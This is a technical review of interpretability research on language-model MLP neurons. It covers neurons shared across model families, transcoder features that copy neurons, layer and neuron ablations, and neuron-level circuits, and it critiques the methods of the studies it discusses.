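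### Counts up to 30 billion parameters

Dravid and colleagues extended the comparison to different model families: Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5. They matched models of about the same size on 10 million tokens, from roughly 100 million parameters (40,000 neurons) to 30 billion (2 million neurons). The number of Rosetta neurons followed a power law,

number of matches = c × Nᵅ

where N is the average number of neurons in the two models and α is between 0.5 and 0.7. If α is 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has four times as many matches, so the matched share falls by 60%. The exponent stayed in this range when a neuron had to match in two other families instead of one.

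The first null baseline used untrained models. The same procedure found few matches in them, and the number did not grow consistently with model size. The second used trained models but shuffled the token positions in one model's activations, which left about 20 to 100 matches, again with no trend.

These baselines rule out architecture and activation strength as explanations, but they don't show how complex the shared responses are. Shuffling removes everything both models take from the text, including the identity of the current token, so two neurons that respond to "the" count as much as two that respond to legal writing. Shuffling activations only among occurrences of the same token would distinguish the two cases.

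A further test used pairs of Pythia models that differ only in seed, so the training text and the number of tokens seen were the same at every size:

| Model | Neurons | Matches before training | After 1,000 steps | After 143,000 steps | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3,072 | 51 | 254 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31M | 6,144 | 101 | 630 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70M | 12,288 | 143 | 417 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
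| 160M | 36,864 | 97 | 5,192 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410M | 98,304 | 106 | 9,770 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The final counts fit a power law with an exponent of 0.68, which hardly changed after 25,000 steps. Five model sizes are few to fit a power law, though, and the exponent from 160M to 410M is only 0.50.

The two largest models had far more matches after 1,000 steps, less than 1% of training, than at the end. Perhaps the models trained from each seed first learn the same simple statistics, such as which tokens are common, and many of the matching neurons later change.

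The table also shows that the share of neurons with a match depends heavily on the matching rule. In Pythia-160M, 8.6% of neurons have a mutual nearest neighbour in another seed, but only about 1.3% passed the threshold in *Universal Neurons*. Changing the model family has a smaller effect. Pythia-160M had 3,156 matches with its own second seed and 2,672 with GPT-2 small, which has a different architecture and training text.

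Matches with Qwen2.5 are harder to interpret because its neurons are gated. The sign of a gated neuron's activation is arbitrary, so a perfect counterpart could have a correlation of −1, and the matching rule would miss it. The paper's formula covers only ungated neurons, so it isn't clear whether the team used the signed product for Qwen. If it did, the counts would be too low, but the exponent wouldn't change if the same share was missed at every size.

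### A capacity model

Dravid and colleagues explain the power law with a model in which features compete for neurons. They rank the features by importance and assume that the feature of rank r has importance wᵣ proportional to 1/rᵝ, with β above 1. Each feature also has an isolation score sᵣ, which compares how much of the variation in its best neuron comes from that feature with how much comes from everything else. A score of 3 means three parts signal to one part interference. The network then chooses the scores that maximise

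Σᵣ wᵣ ln(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σᵣ sᵣ ≤ κN

Because of the logarithm, isolating a feature further brings less and less benefit. The limit grows with the number of neurons N because each neuron has limited variation to divide.

At the best allocation, a little more isolation must bring the same gain for every feature that has any. That gain is wᵣ/(1 + sᵣ), so 1 + sᵣ must be proportional to wᵣ. This gives

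sᵣ = (r₀/r)ᵝ − 1 for r below r₀, and 0 for the rest

where r₀ is the rank at which isolation runs out. Adding up the scores uses an amount proportional to r₀ᵝ, so r₀ grows as N^(1/β). A feature produces a match if its score exceeds a fixed threshold, which happens up to a fixed fraction of r₀. The number of matches therefore also grows as N^(1/β).

For example, let β be 2, r₀ be 100 and the threshold be 3. The first 50 features pass, because (100/50)² − 1 = 3. With four times as many neurons, r₀ roughly doubles, and so does the number of features that pass. The feature of rank 10 also becomes much cleaner, as its score rises from 99 to about 400. Larger models should therefore have more shared neurons, and each should be more selective, but the majority of neurons that mix many features should also grow.

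The observed exponents correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2. Dravid and colleagues didn't measure β independently, so the model explains why a power law is plausible without predicting its exponent. Their simulations recovered the expected exponents, but the simulated neurons had the predicted isolation scores built in, so the simulations test the matching procedure, not whether real networks divide their capacity this way. The model also treats all neurons as one pool, so it makes no prediction about layers.

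### Growing selectivity

The prediction that shared neurons become more selective is a better test. Dravid and colleagues measured the kurtosis of each neuron's vocabulary projection, which is high when the neuron strongly affects a few tokens. Average kurtosis rose with model size among Rosetta neurons in Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, but stayed low among other neurons. Vocabulary kurtosis tends to be higher in late layers, so the average could change if the matches shifted to different layers. The kurtosis of the neurons' readings, which doesn't involve the vocabulary, showed the same trend in Pythia.

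As Pythia and Qwen2.5 models increased in size, code and mathematics made up a growing share of the Rosetta neurons' strongest activations, relative to how common such text was. Randomly chosen other neurons had no such trend.

In layer 16 of Pythia-6.9B, halfway up the model, the team picked the Rosetta neuron that responded most strongly to JavaScript and used its average activation to find JavaScript among functions in six programming languages. The neuron reached an F1 of 0.98, as good as prompting the whole model to name the language. A non-Rosetta neuron chosen the same way from the same layer reached 0.09, barely above the 0.06 expected by chance. This compares only one neuron of each kind, but it shows that recurrence can be used to identify a very precise neuron that its label alone would not distinguish. The Rosetta neuron's position also fits the earlier probing results for programming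 languages.

### Depth across model families

Dravid and colleagues give a breakdown by depth in an appendix. They divided the layers of each Pythia model into 12 bins by relative depth and computed the share of its matches with OPT in each bin. The matches were spread unevenly over many depths. In Pythia-6.9B, they were concentrated in the early layers, but the profile differed between model sizes. The team concluded that the power law doesn't come from one part of the network.

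This is evidence that shared neurons don't appear at a fixed depth, at least for matches between Pythia and OPT. But the breakdown has no null baseline for each depth, and it doesn't show whether the two neurons in a pair lie at similar depths. Some clearly don't, as in one published trio of neurons from layer 0 of Pythia-160M, layer 0 of OPT-125M and layer 9 of GPT-2 small, all 12-layer models. A late neuron can respond much like an early one because the residual stream still carries the information that early layers read. Plotting each neuron's depth against its partner's would show how common such cases are.

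Whole layers are more consistent across models than individual neurons are. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared 24 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters by checking which prompts produced similar activations in each layer. These similarities changed with depth within a model but were largely the same at corresponding depths in different models, even in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Models can therefore form a similar sequence of representations without having the same neurons in corresponding layers.

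### Learned features that copy neurons

Neurons can also recur as features in transcoders, which are trained to imitate an MLP layer and built to replace it. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features resemble neurons, even though a transcoder learns its features from random starting weights and isn't required to match individual neurons.

A feature counts as a copy if its input and output weights both have a cosine above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis, with those of the same neuron. For the input side of a gated neuron, the comparison uses g + r or g − r, depending on the sign of the neuron's activation. Chance can't explain cosines this high, because in a stream with 2,560 dimensions, the best of 20,000 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.09 with a given feature.

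They examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Copies are a minority of the features but are active much more often than the rest. These are the shares of active features that copy a neuron, averaged over each half of the layers, for seven of the transcoders:

| Model | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, about 47 features active per token | 22% | 53% |
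| Gemma 3 4B, about 154 active per token | 41% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 34% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 46% | 55% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43% | 35% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 26% | 14% |

The share was higher in the second half for 11 of the 13 transcoders, all except those for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 1.7B. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest this may be because early neurons are more polysemantic and so less useful to copy. The share depends on the transcoder as well as the model. In the first half, it differs by almost a factor of two between the two transcoders for Gemma 3 4B, although they imitate the same neurons. Starting a transcoder for layer 22 from neuron directions instead of random ones also raised the share of features whose input weights had a cosine above 0.5 with a neuron's, from 11% to 92%.

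Features that were copies of neurons were also the most likely to reappear in a second transcoder trained from a different seed. With 32,000 features for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, about 94% of the copies reappeared, compared with roughly 9% of the other features. Another training method, with 262,000 features, produced about 67,000 that reappeared but only 13,000 copies, so most of the features that reappeared were not copies.

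The copied neurons aren't necessarily interpretable. With 256,000 features, the transcoder had a feature with closely matching output weights for 93% of the neurons in layer 22, far more than the share of neurons that recur between models. A transcoder has to reproduce a sum over neurons, so copying them is an obvious solution whether or not they have a clear meaning. Recurrence in another model is evidence that a neuron tracks something in the text, but copying is evidence only that it contributes to its layer's output.

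The copies were also active about a third as often as the corresponding neurons in layer 22. They may represent the cleaner part of what a polysemantic neuron responds to.

### Recurrence without meaning, and meaning without recurrence

A neuron that recurs across models can be hard to name. Position neurons recur in GPT-2, for example, although the text that activates them has no common subject. Neurons that are easy to describe can also fail to recur. If a small model has one neuron for capital letters and a larger model has several finer ones, at most one of those can form a mutual pair with the small model's neuron, even if they are all easy to describe.

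Searches for matching neurons also miss features spread over many neurons. This is the larger gap, and it probably affects early layers most. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for 1,500 two-word phrases in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. For each phrase, they chose the most accurate single neuron and the most accurate single transcoder feature, then checked whether the text that activated each one most strongly contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of the phrases with transcoder features and for none with neurons. The difference depends on the transcoder, since the figure for an ordinary one on Qwen 3 4B was only 2.6%. Still, a search for matching neurons would find hardly any of these phrases, even if every model represented all of them.

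*SharedSAE* (2026) suggests similar caution for the residual stream, where the best one-to-one matches between coordinates in different models had a median absolute correlation of only 0.14. When one set of features was trained to describe several models together, each feature's activation in one model, after rescaling, accounted for about 70% of the variation in its activation in another. Training for agreement makes some agreement inevitable, and there is less reason to expect matches between stream coordinates than between MLP neurons. Still, the models clearly shared information that comparing single coordinates could not reveal.

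## Ablation and circuit studies

A neuron that recurs in every model may still have no effect on the models' predictions. To find out whether a model uses a neuron, a group of neurons or a whole layer, researchers change it and measure how the output changes. Gurnee and colleagues did this with the French neuron, and Zhang and colleagues did it with groups of neurons in T5's last four layers. Repeating the same intervention at every layer shows where the model is most sensitive, which may not be where people can interpret the most neurons.

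### Deleting and swapping layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) either deleted a layer, so that the residual stream skipped it, or swapped it with the next one. They did this at every depth in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models and compared the predictions with those of the intact models. The altered models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy without retraining, and changes near either end of the network did the most damage. Deleting or moving the first layer ruined every model. Swapping the last two layers was about as bad in some models, though GPT-2 mostly tolerated it.

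Swapping two neighbouring middle layers did less harm than deleting one. This suggests that these layers work partly independently, on a residual stream that changes little between them. If layer 15 depended heavily on layer 14's output, running layer 15 first should do serious damage. The result fits gradual build-up better than a strict sequence of steps.

Lad and colleagues nevertheless propose four stages. They combine the interventions with other measurements on up to 16 models, including some from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families:

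| Stage | Position | Proposed job | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | First few layers | Join tokens into words and names | Deletion does great damage; attention goes to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Up to about the midpoint | Build features of meaning | Probes for word sense become most accurate; predictions stay uncertain |
| Prediction ensembling | From about the midpoint | Turn features into candidate next tokens | Prediction neurons appear; predictions become more certain |
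| Residual sharpening | Roughly the last tenth | Remove what is no longer needed | Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons; MLP outputs grow |

The interventions distinguish only the earliest and latest layers from the middle ones. Evidence for the boundary between feature engineering and prediction ensembling comes from probes, the logit lens and output weights. The output weights are weak evidence because scores over the vocabulary favour late layers anyway and can't reliably separate prediction neurons from suppression neurons in the gated Llama and Qwen models.

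Lad and colleagues' description of the first stage doesn't fit every model either. They treat the first layer as an extension of the embedding that depends only on the current token, but Gibson found hundreds of neurons in GPT-2's first layer that respond to the surrounding text.

Across models, the stages vary less in position than in how many neurons they contain. Prediction neurons were most common about 85% of the way through the layers. But in the best of Microsoft's Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons per layer were prediction neurons and 25% were suppression neurons, five to eight times the density in GPT-2.

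Several later findings fit the order of the stages. Language-specific neurons concentrate in late layers, where the model has to produce words in the right language, and the weights of gated models suggest enrichment before depletion. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) tracked how GPT-2 Small's prediction forms using a tuned lens, a logit lens with a trained correction for each layer. The share of tokens predicted correctly rose from 9% after layer 0 to 13% after layer 4. It rose by 5 to 6 percentage points in each of layers 7, 8 and 9, and by less than 2 in layer 11, the last.

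### A case for the last layer

*Darkness Visible* also makes the strongest case that readable structure is concentrated at one depth. It concerns a set of neurons in layer 11 of GPT-2 Small that Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, had found like this:

1. Find the linear function that best predicts the MLP's output from its input, using 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text.
2. Measure the error on each token, which shows how much the MLP does there that a single matrix couldn't.
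3. Compare how often each neuron fires (has an activation above 0.1) on the 25% of tokens with the smallest error and the 5% with the largest.

Neuron 2123 fired on 0.4% of the first kind of token and 80.7% of the second. Seven other neurons did the opposite, each firing on 75–99% of the first kind and 16–26% of the second. Balogh calls 2123 the exception neuron and the other seven consensus neurons. Each consensus neuron also has a label describing what it fires on, such as "and" and "but" in the middle of a clause for neuron 2, and currencies, dates and names for neuron 2600.

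Balogh describes the exception neuron as 93–98% mutually exclusive with each consensus neuron, but the measure is one minus the Jaccard overlap, which depends heavily on firing rates. Neuron 2 fires on 78.3% of tokens and the exception neuron on 11.3%, so they would score 89% even if they were independent. They actually score 95.7%, and they fire together on 18,259 tokens instead of the 44,200 expected by chance, so the effect is real. But neuron 2 still fires on about a third of the tokens that activate the exception neuron, so the paper's description of "a hard IF/ELSE" is too strong.

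Counting the active consensus neurons gives a clearer pattern. When none of the seven fired, the exception neuron fired on 94.7% of tokens and the MLP's output had an average length of 194. When all seven fired, the figures were 0.5% and 70. Balogh also tried 1,000 random sets of seven frequent neurons and one rare one. The widest range in the rare neuron's firing rate was 53.5 percentage points, compared with 94.2 for the exception neuron.

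Random sets are a lenient baseline because the search had picked the real neurons for changing in opposite directions between the two kinds of token. Repeating the search in an untrained model would be fairer. Balogh checked neuron 2123 in an untrained copy and found no pattern, but that neuron is unrelated to the one with the same number in the trained model.

### What removing the neurons does

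Removing the whole layer 11 MLP raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) by 43.3% on tokens where the consensus broke down and by 10.1% on tokens with full consensus. The number of active consensus neurons therefore shows how much the MLP matters for a token, but this may be only because it tracks how hard the token is to predict. Before the MLP runs, the model's top candidate has an average probability of 0.25 at full consensus and 0.06 when no consensus neuron fires.

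Removing only the exception neuron changed perplexity by less than 0.1%. Balogh therefore calls it a "vote counter", meaning that it indicates how the layer is processing a token but does not control that processing.

*Darkness Visible* adds 19 more neurons to the exception neuron and sorts the 20 into three tiers. Five "Core" neurons push towards function words such as "the", ten "Differentiators" mostly suppress wrong candidates, and five "Specialists" detect boundaries such as paragraph breaks. Setting the tiers to zero had these effects:

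| Neurons removed | Number | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 5 | +0.2% |
| Differentiators | 10 | +1.3% |
| Specialists | 5 | −0.3% |
| All three | 20 | +2.1% |

The Core neurons account for 54% of the length of the MLP's output on exception tokens but hardly affect the prediction, so a large activation does not reliably indicate importance. The full set, 20 of the 3,072 neurons, has a measurable effect, but it is hard to tell whether that effect is unusual without a comparison with 20 other active neurons.

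Balogh also argues that the MLP is counterproductive when at least five consensus neurons fire. At full consensus, the MLP lowered the average probability of the correct token by 0.020, but removing it made perplexity 10.1% worse. Both can be true because perplexity penalises very low probabilities much more than an average does. For example, if the MLP changes the probabilities of two correct tokens from 0.90 and 0.01 to 0.85 and 0.03, their average falls from 0.455 to 0.44, but perplexity improves from 10.5 to 6.3. Skipping the MLP at full consensus would probably make the model worse by the measure on which it was trained.

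Earlier work had identified "knowledge neurons" by estimating which neurons most affect a factual answer. Balogh also applied this method to layer 11 with 20 prompts and found largely the same neurons each time, many of them among the consensus and exception neurons. Setting the top 20 neurons for each prompt to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. These neurons therefore don't seem to store the facts in this layer, though middle layers may well be different.

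### Do the neurons fire together?

The evidence for co-activation is mixed. The overlap between Core neurons is at least 0.91 and reaches 0.998. Balogh points out that two independent neurons would overlap by 0.90 if each fired on 95% of tokens. But if each fired on 99.9%, they would overlap by 0.998, so neurons that are nearly always active could reach the highest observed overlap by chance.

The definition of firing makes this more likely. *Darkness Visible* counts a neuron as firing if the absolute value of its activation exceeds 0.1. GELU returns values as low as −0.17, so a neuron with a mildly negative activation can count too. At this threshold the exception neuron fires on 70.9% of tokens, and the paper has to use a second threshold of 1.0 to get back to 11.3%. (In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, the rate was 11.3% at 0.1 and 6.2% at 1.0.) An appendix shows that most of the 20 neurons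 fire about as often when the exception neuron is strongly active as they do overall, so those neurons are not specific to exceptions.

Neurons 584 and 2378, both Differentiators, are a more convincing pair. Each fires on about 6% of tokens, and they almost always fire together, with an overlap of 0.889 compared with 0.03 expected by chance. Their output directions suppress candidates.

### The survey of all twelve layers

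Balogh then looked for the same structure at every depth:

| Layers | Firing rate of exception neuron | Highest overlap | Pairs above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 6–15% | 0.06–0.16 | 0 |
| 4–6 | 12–15% | 0.13–0.18 | 0 |
| 7–9 | 25–36% | 0.26–0.36 | 0 |
| 10 | 38.5% | 0.38 | 0 |
| 11, automatic search | 10.9% | 0.12 | 0 |
| 11, known neurons | 11.3% | 0.998 | 4 |

Balogh concludes from the gap between 0.38 and 0.998 that the structure "crystallizes only at the terminal layer", but the two numbers come from different procedures. The 0.38 comes from an automatic search of every layer, while the 0.998 comes from neurons that Balogh had already identified in layer 11. In layer 11, the automatic search found a highest overlap of only 0.12, lower than in layers 4–10, and missed both the Core neurons and the suppression pair. Since the search missed structure known to exist in layer 11, it can't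 show that the structure is absent from other layers.

The values from the automatic search also rise with the firing rate. Two independent neurons that each fire on 38.5% of tokens would overlap by 0.24, compared with 0.06 at a firing rate of 11%. Some of the rise towards layer 10 may therefore be due to chance.

*The Discrete Charm of the MLP* reports a more gradual change across the layers of the same model. In layers 1–3 it finds a simpler form of the structure, single "gateway" neurons for exceptions. It finds nothing clear in layers 4–6, and then sets of consensus neurons that grow from one to three to seven between layers 7 and 11.

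All of this evidence comes from one model, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 Small, and from encyclopaedic text. Balogh predicts that the same structure will appear in the final layer of deeper models, such as the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium, but hasn't tested this. Until someone does, the last layer of GPT-2 Small is one well-described example, and the claim that other layers have nothing comparable is unproven.

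### Rare-token neurons

Another line of work on last layers looks for neurons that affect the prediction of rare tokens. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, set each neuron in the last MLP of several Pythia and GPT-2 models to its average activation. This is easy to compute in the last layer, because only normalisation and the final matrix come afterwards. If a neuron has activation a, average ā and output weights o, the intervention simply changes the stream from x to

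x + (ā − a) o

Liu and colleagues ranked neurons by the average absolute change in loss on rare tokens when each was ablated. In Pythia-410M, the effect fell with rank as a power law for about 11% of neurons and much faster for another 87%. The top 1.7% had larger effects than the power law predicted. The paper calls this group the plateau and its members rare-token neurons. The plateau grew gradually during training.

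In a follow-up, *Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) ran the same analysis on common tokens and found no plateau. This is good evidence that the neurons matter particularly for rare tokens. The result also held when the team changed the definition of "rare".

The evidence that these neurons co-activate is much weaker. *Emergent Specialization* reports in its main text an average cosine similarity of 0.41 between their activations, compared with 0.03 for random neurons. But the correlations in its appendix are only 0.004 to 0.052, compared with −0.007 to 0.017 for random neurons. In GPT-2 Small, the model Balogh studied, the correlations are 0.017 and 0.019 for the two kinds of rare-token neuron and 0.017 for random neurons.

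A cosine doesn't subtract each neuron's average, so two unrelated neurons can have a high cosine if both are usually positive. For independent neurons with mean m and standard deviation s, it is about

m² / (m² + s²)

which equals 0.41 when the mean is 0.83 standard deviations. Differences in average activation could thus explain the gap between the two measures. If so, the correlations are the better guide, and they show very little coordination.

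Liu and colleagues also counted how many independent directions account for 95% of the variation in a group's activations. Groups of rare-token neurons had 72–81% as many of these directions as neurons, compared with 82–90% for random groups. The rare-token neurons share somewhat more variation than random ones, though most of their variation is still separate.

*Distributed Specialization* concludes that rare-token neurons are coordinated but don't form a module, because community detection found no more clustering among them than among random neurons. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) reports the same, with a modularity of only 0.08. But the graph in *Distributed Specialization* contains only rare-token neurons. A single group has a modularity of zero, so one tight module would produce a low score too. Testing for a module requires a graph that also includes the layer's other neurons.

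These papers identify rare-token neurons as a second kind of specialised neuron in the last MLP. None of them examined earlier MLPs, so they can't show that these neurons are concentrated in the last layer, or whether layer 5 has some too.

### Grammar in the early layers

*Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* studies neurons at the other end of the network. For each neuron, the team recorded the values just before the activation function (the gate values in gated models) and rescaled them to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then measured how far the distribution of these values was from a normal curve using the Wasserstein distance, the average distance values must move to turn one distribution into the other. Neurons with a high distance tend to have very different values for similar inputs.

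In one such neuron in Pythia 1.4B, the pairs of similar inputs that it separated most were mainly grammatical words, such as "for" and "the". In eight of the ten most strongly separated pairs, both pre-activations were negative, but one was much more negative than the other. GELU turns a strongly negative value into almost zero and a mildly negative one into a small negative number, so the outputs still differ.

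To test whether models use these differences, the team set only the negative readings of selected neurons to zero. Doing this to the 2% of neurons with the highest distance in every layer doubled the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. As a control, the team did the same to neurons with the lowest distance, adding more until perplexity rose as much as it did with 1% of the high-distance neurons. In Llama, this took 35–40% of all neurons. But only the intervention on the high-distance neurons greatly reduced grammatical accuracy, measured by how often the model gave a correct sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical incorrect one.

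The team then divided Llama's 32 layers into eight groups of four and intervened on one group at a time. The early groups had much stronger effects than the later ones. Changing 1% of neurons in the first four layers raised the error by 20% on words such as "any" and "ever", which usually need a negative context. When the team added groups one after another, starting with the earliest, errors accumulated.

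In Pythia, pairs with two negative readings were most common in layer 2. They were rarer in Llama, but still more common in early layers than in late ones, and the intervention caused the most errors in the layers with the most such pairs.

This is direct evidence that neurons with a specialised role exist outside the late layers. It is weaker evidence that they are concentrated in early layers. The team chose a fixed share of neurons in every layer, so the experiment doesn't measure how many specialised neurons each layer has. The well-matched control covers the whole model, but the layer-by-layer results need their own, because changing any neurons in the first four layers might do more damage than changing the same number near the end.

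The neurons are also hard to name, and although they are important, nobody has given them labels as simple as "French text". They separate many kinds of grammatical word, and ablating them affects how the model handles many grammatical rules at once.

### Circuits made of neurons

An ablation starts with a neuron or layer and asks what it affects. Circuit tracing starts with a behaviour and looks for the smallest set of units that accounts for it. Arora and colleagues did this with single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. One behaviour was subject–verb agreement, as in "The secretaries near the cars have", where the verb must match "secretaries". They measured the difference between the scores of the plural and singular verb, and built the circuit in four steps:

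1. Run the sentence and its counterpart with the subject's number switched ("The secretary near the cars").
2. For each neuron at each word, take the difference between its two activations.
3. Multiply it by a gradient that estimates how strongly the neuron affects the score difference. To compute the gradient, they replaced the model's nonlinear parts with linear approximations that fit the current sentence.
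4. Keep the neurons with the highest results.

Two tests on new sentences measured whether the circuit was faithful and complete. A circuit is faithful if the model still makes the right choice when every MLP neuron outside the circuit is held at its average activation. It is complete if holding the neurons inside the circuit at their averages destroys the behaviour. About 200 neurons, or one in 2,300, came close to perfect on both tests, averaged over four types of sentence.

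Arora and colleagues found that important neurons were spread more evenly over the layers than the important coordinates of the MLP's output, which were mostly in the last two layers. The highest-scoring neurons were still concentrated in later layers. Arora and colleagues list the 100 highest-scoring entries for sentences like the one about the secretaries, counting a neuron separately at each word. None is below layer 12, and 54 are in the last four layers. At the subject and the word after it, the listed neurons are in layers 12–25 and mostly relate to whether a noun is plural. At the last word before the verb, they are in layers 18–31, and many affect the form of the verb.

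Two interventions on grammar in the same family of model point to different depths, probably mainly because the circuit study compares each sentence with a near-identical one. An early neuron that recognises "secretaries" and "secretary" equally well as nouns has the same activation in both sentences, so it scores zero even if the model needs it. In the faithfulness test, the neuron keeps its average activation, which is close to its normal one because the test sentences follow similar templates. Setting negative readings to zero, however, disrupts such a neuron in every sentence. That experiment therefore gives a more general picture of what the model's grammar depends on than the circuit, which shows where the model handles the difference between singular and plural.

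A second task required two steps, as in "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, 257 neurons passed the threshold. Arora and colleagues picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups:

| Group | Layers of its neurons |
|---|---|
| Dallas | 0, 5 |
| State | 0, 2, 4, 19, 21, 21 |
| Capital | 3, 4, 13, 16, 19, 20 |
| Texas | 6, 21 |
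| "Say a capital" | 17, 21, 23, 23 |
| "Say Austin" | 30, 31, 31 |

The groups appear in a sensible order, with the city first, then the state, then the kind of answer, and finally the answer. But four of the six groups span at least six layers, and the "state" and "capital" groups contain both early and late neurons. Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen number changed the top prediction for every group except "state". For instance, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

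The table shows that neurons with understandable effects on one answer occur from the first layer to the last. The team chose these 23 neurons for their clear descriptions, so the table can't be used to estimate what share of the circuit is interpretable at each depth.

Arora and colleagues also removed 12 neurons from their circuits by hand because these neurons were active on every dataset and at many positions. Each is in a different layer, between layers 2 and 23. Neurons that are nearly always active therefore occur at many depths in Llama, which is another reason to doubt that the frequently active neurons in GPT-2's last layer are unique to that layer.

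### Tracing a neuron's inputs

Circuits for a single behaviour say little about an average neuron. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, studied all MLP neurons in four GPT-2 models and Qwen2.5-0.5B. They wanted to know how many earlier components determine whether a neuron activates. The residual stream is a sum, so a neuron's reading is a sum too, with one term for each earlier neuron and each attention output. If an earlier component has activation c and output weights u, and the neuron has input weights r, the relevance of that component is

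(r · u)² × variance of c

with c adjusted for normalisation. A component is relevant if it writes in a direction that the neuron reads and if its activation varies. Knittel and Pfister kept the most relevant components for each neuron, replaced the others with their averages, and checked how well the new reading matched the real one.

With 5% of components, most layers scored above 0.9 at telling active from inactive tokens, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random selections did much worse, even with 25% of components. Even a sparse selection can be large, though. A neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Small has 33,792 earlier neurons and 9,216 attention outputs as possible inputs, so 5% is about 2,150 components. Only some of these are active on any one token. If 5% are, as in one of the paper's examples, the neuron responds to about a hundred at a time, which is still a lot for a person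 to read.

The results vary by depth in three ways:

- In the first layer, 1% of components was nearly enough, because the token and position embeddings, which the method always keeps, largely determine the reading.
- In Qwen2.5-0.5B, readings in the middle layers were harder to reproduce than those in early and late layers. In GPT-2, the differences between layers were smaller.
- The layers just below a neuron usually supplied a disproportionate share of its relevant inputs. In GPT-2, layers in the upper half also tended to influence a wider range of later layers than those in the lower half did.

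The share of relevant inputs that come from nearby layers suggests that layers build on one another, with most neurons using the outputs of recent layers rather than the raw token. This may be compatible with the seemingly conflicting finding that neighbouring middle layers can be swapped, because Lad and colleagues measured the final prediction, while Knittel and Pfister measured single activations. Swapping two layers may change many activations without changing the most likely next token.

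Knittel and Pfister also applied the selection to every neuron in every layer at once, so that small errors could add up. Perplexity changed little at first. In the two smaller GPT-2 models, their method lost most of its advantage over a simpler one when it kept between 5% and 10% of components. This happened at around 15% in the two larger GPT-2 models and between 15% and 25% in Qwen. Deeper models may need more inputs because errors pass through more layers. Qwen has only 24 layers, but its gated neurons are harder to reproduce because both readings have to be right.

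A neuron with few inputs isn't necessarily interpretable, because a polysemantic neuron could depend on a small number of components for each of its unrelated triggers. The method narrows down where to look for an explanation of a neuron, and it works at nearly every depth.

### What ablation cannot settle

A small ablation effect in a middle layer is poor evidence that the neurons there do nothing, because later layers can compensate for the damage. Suppose a neuron in layer 10 adds 2 to the score of the right token. If later layers add 1.5 more than usual when it is removed, the ablation shows an effect of only 0.5. A neuron in the last layer that adds 1 would look twice as important, because no later layer can compensate for its removal. Lad and colleagues suggest that such self-repair is one reason models tolerate the loss of middle layers.

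Damage can also grow from layer to layer. If it grows by 5% in each layer, a small disturbance in the first layer of a 32-layer model is 4.5 times as large by the end. Ablating neurons in the first layers may therefore have a large effect as much because many layers follow as because the neurons are important. This applies to the models ruined by removing the first layer and, to some extent, to the grammatical errors in Llama.

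An ablation's result also depends on the value that replaces the original activations. Lad and colleagues set a deleted layer's contribution to zero, which may give later layers an input unlike any in training. In that case, the unfamiliar input itself causes part of the damage. Replacing activations with their average is usually less disruptive, but the average depends on the text used to compute it, and an average over similar sentences preserves much of what those sentences have in common.

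A stricter comparison would also change random neurons in the same layer by the same amount and report only the difference between the two effects. This would remove much of the effect of depth, because both changes would pass through the same later layers. It wouldn't remove the effect of compensation, since later layers may be better at replacing an important neuron than at correcting random noise.
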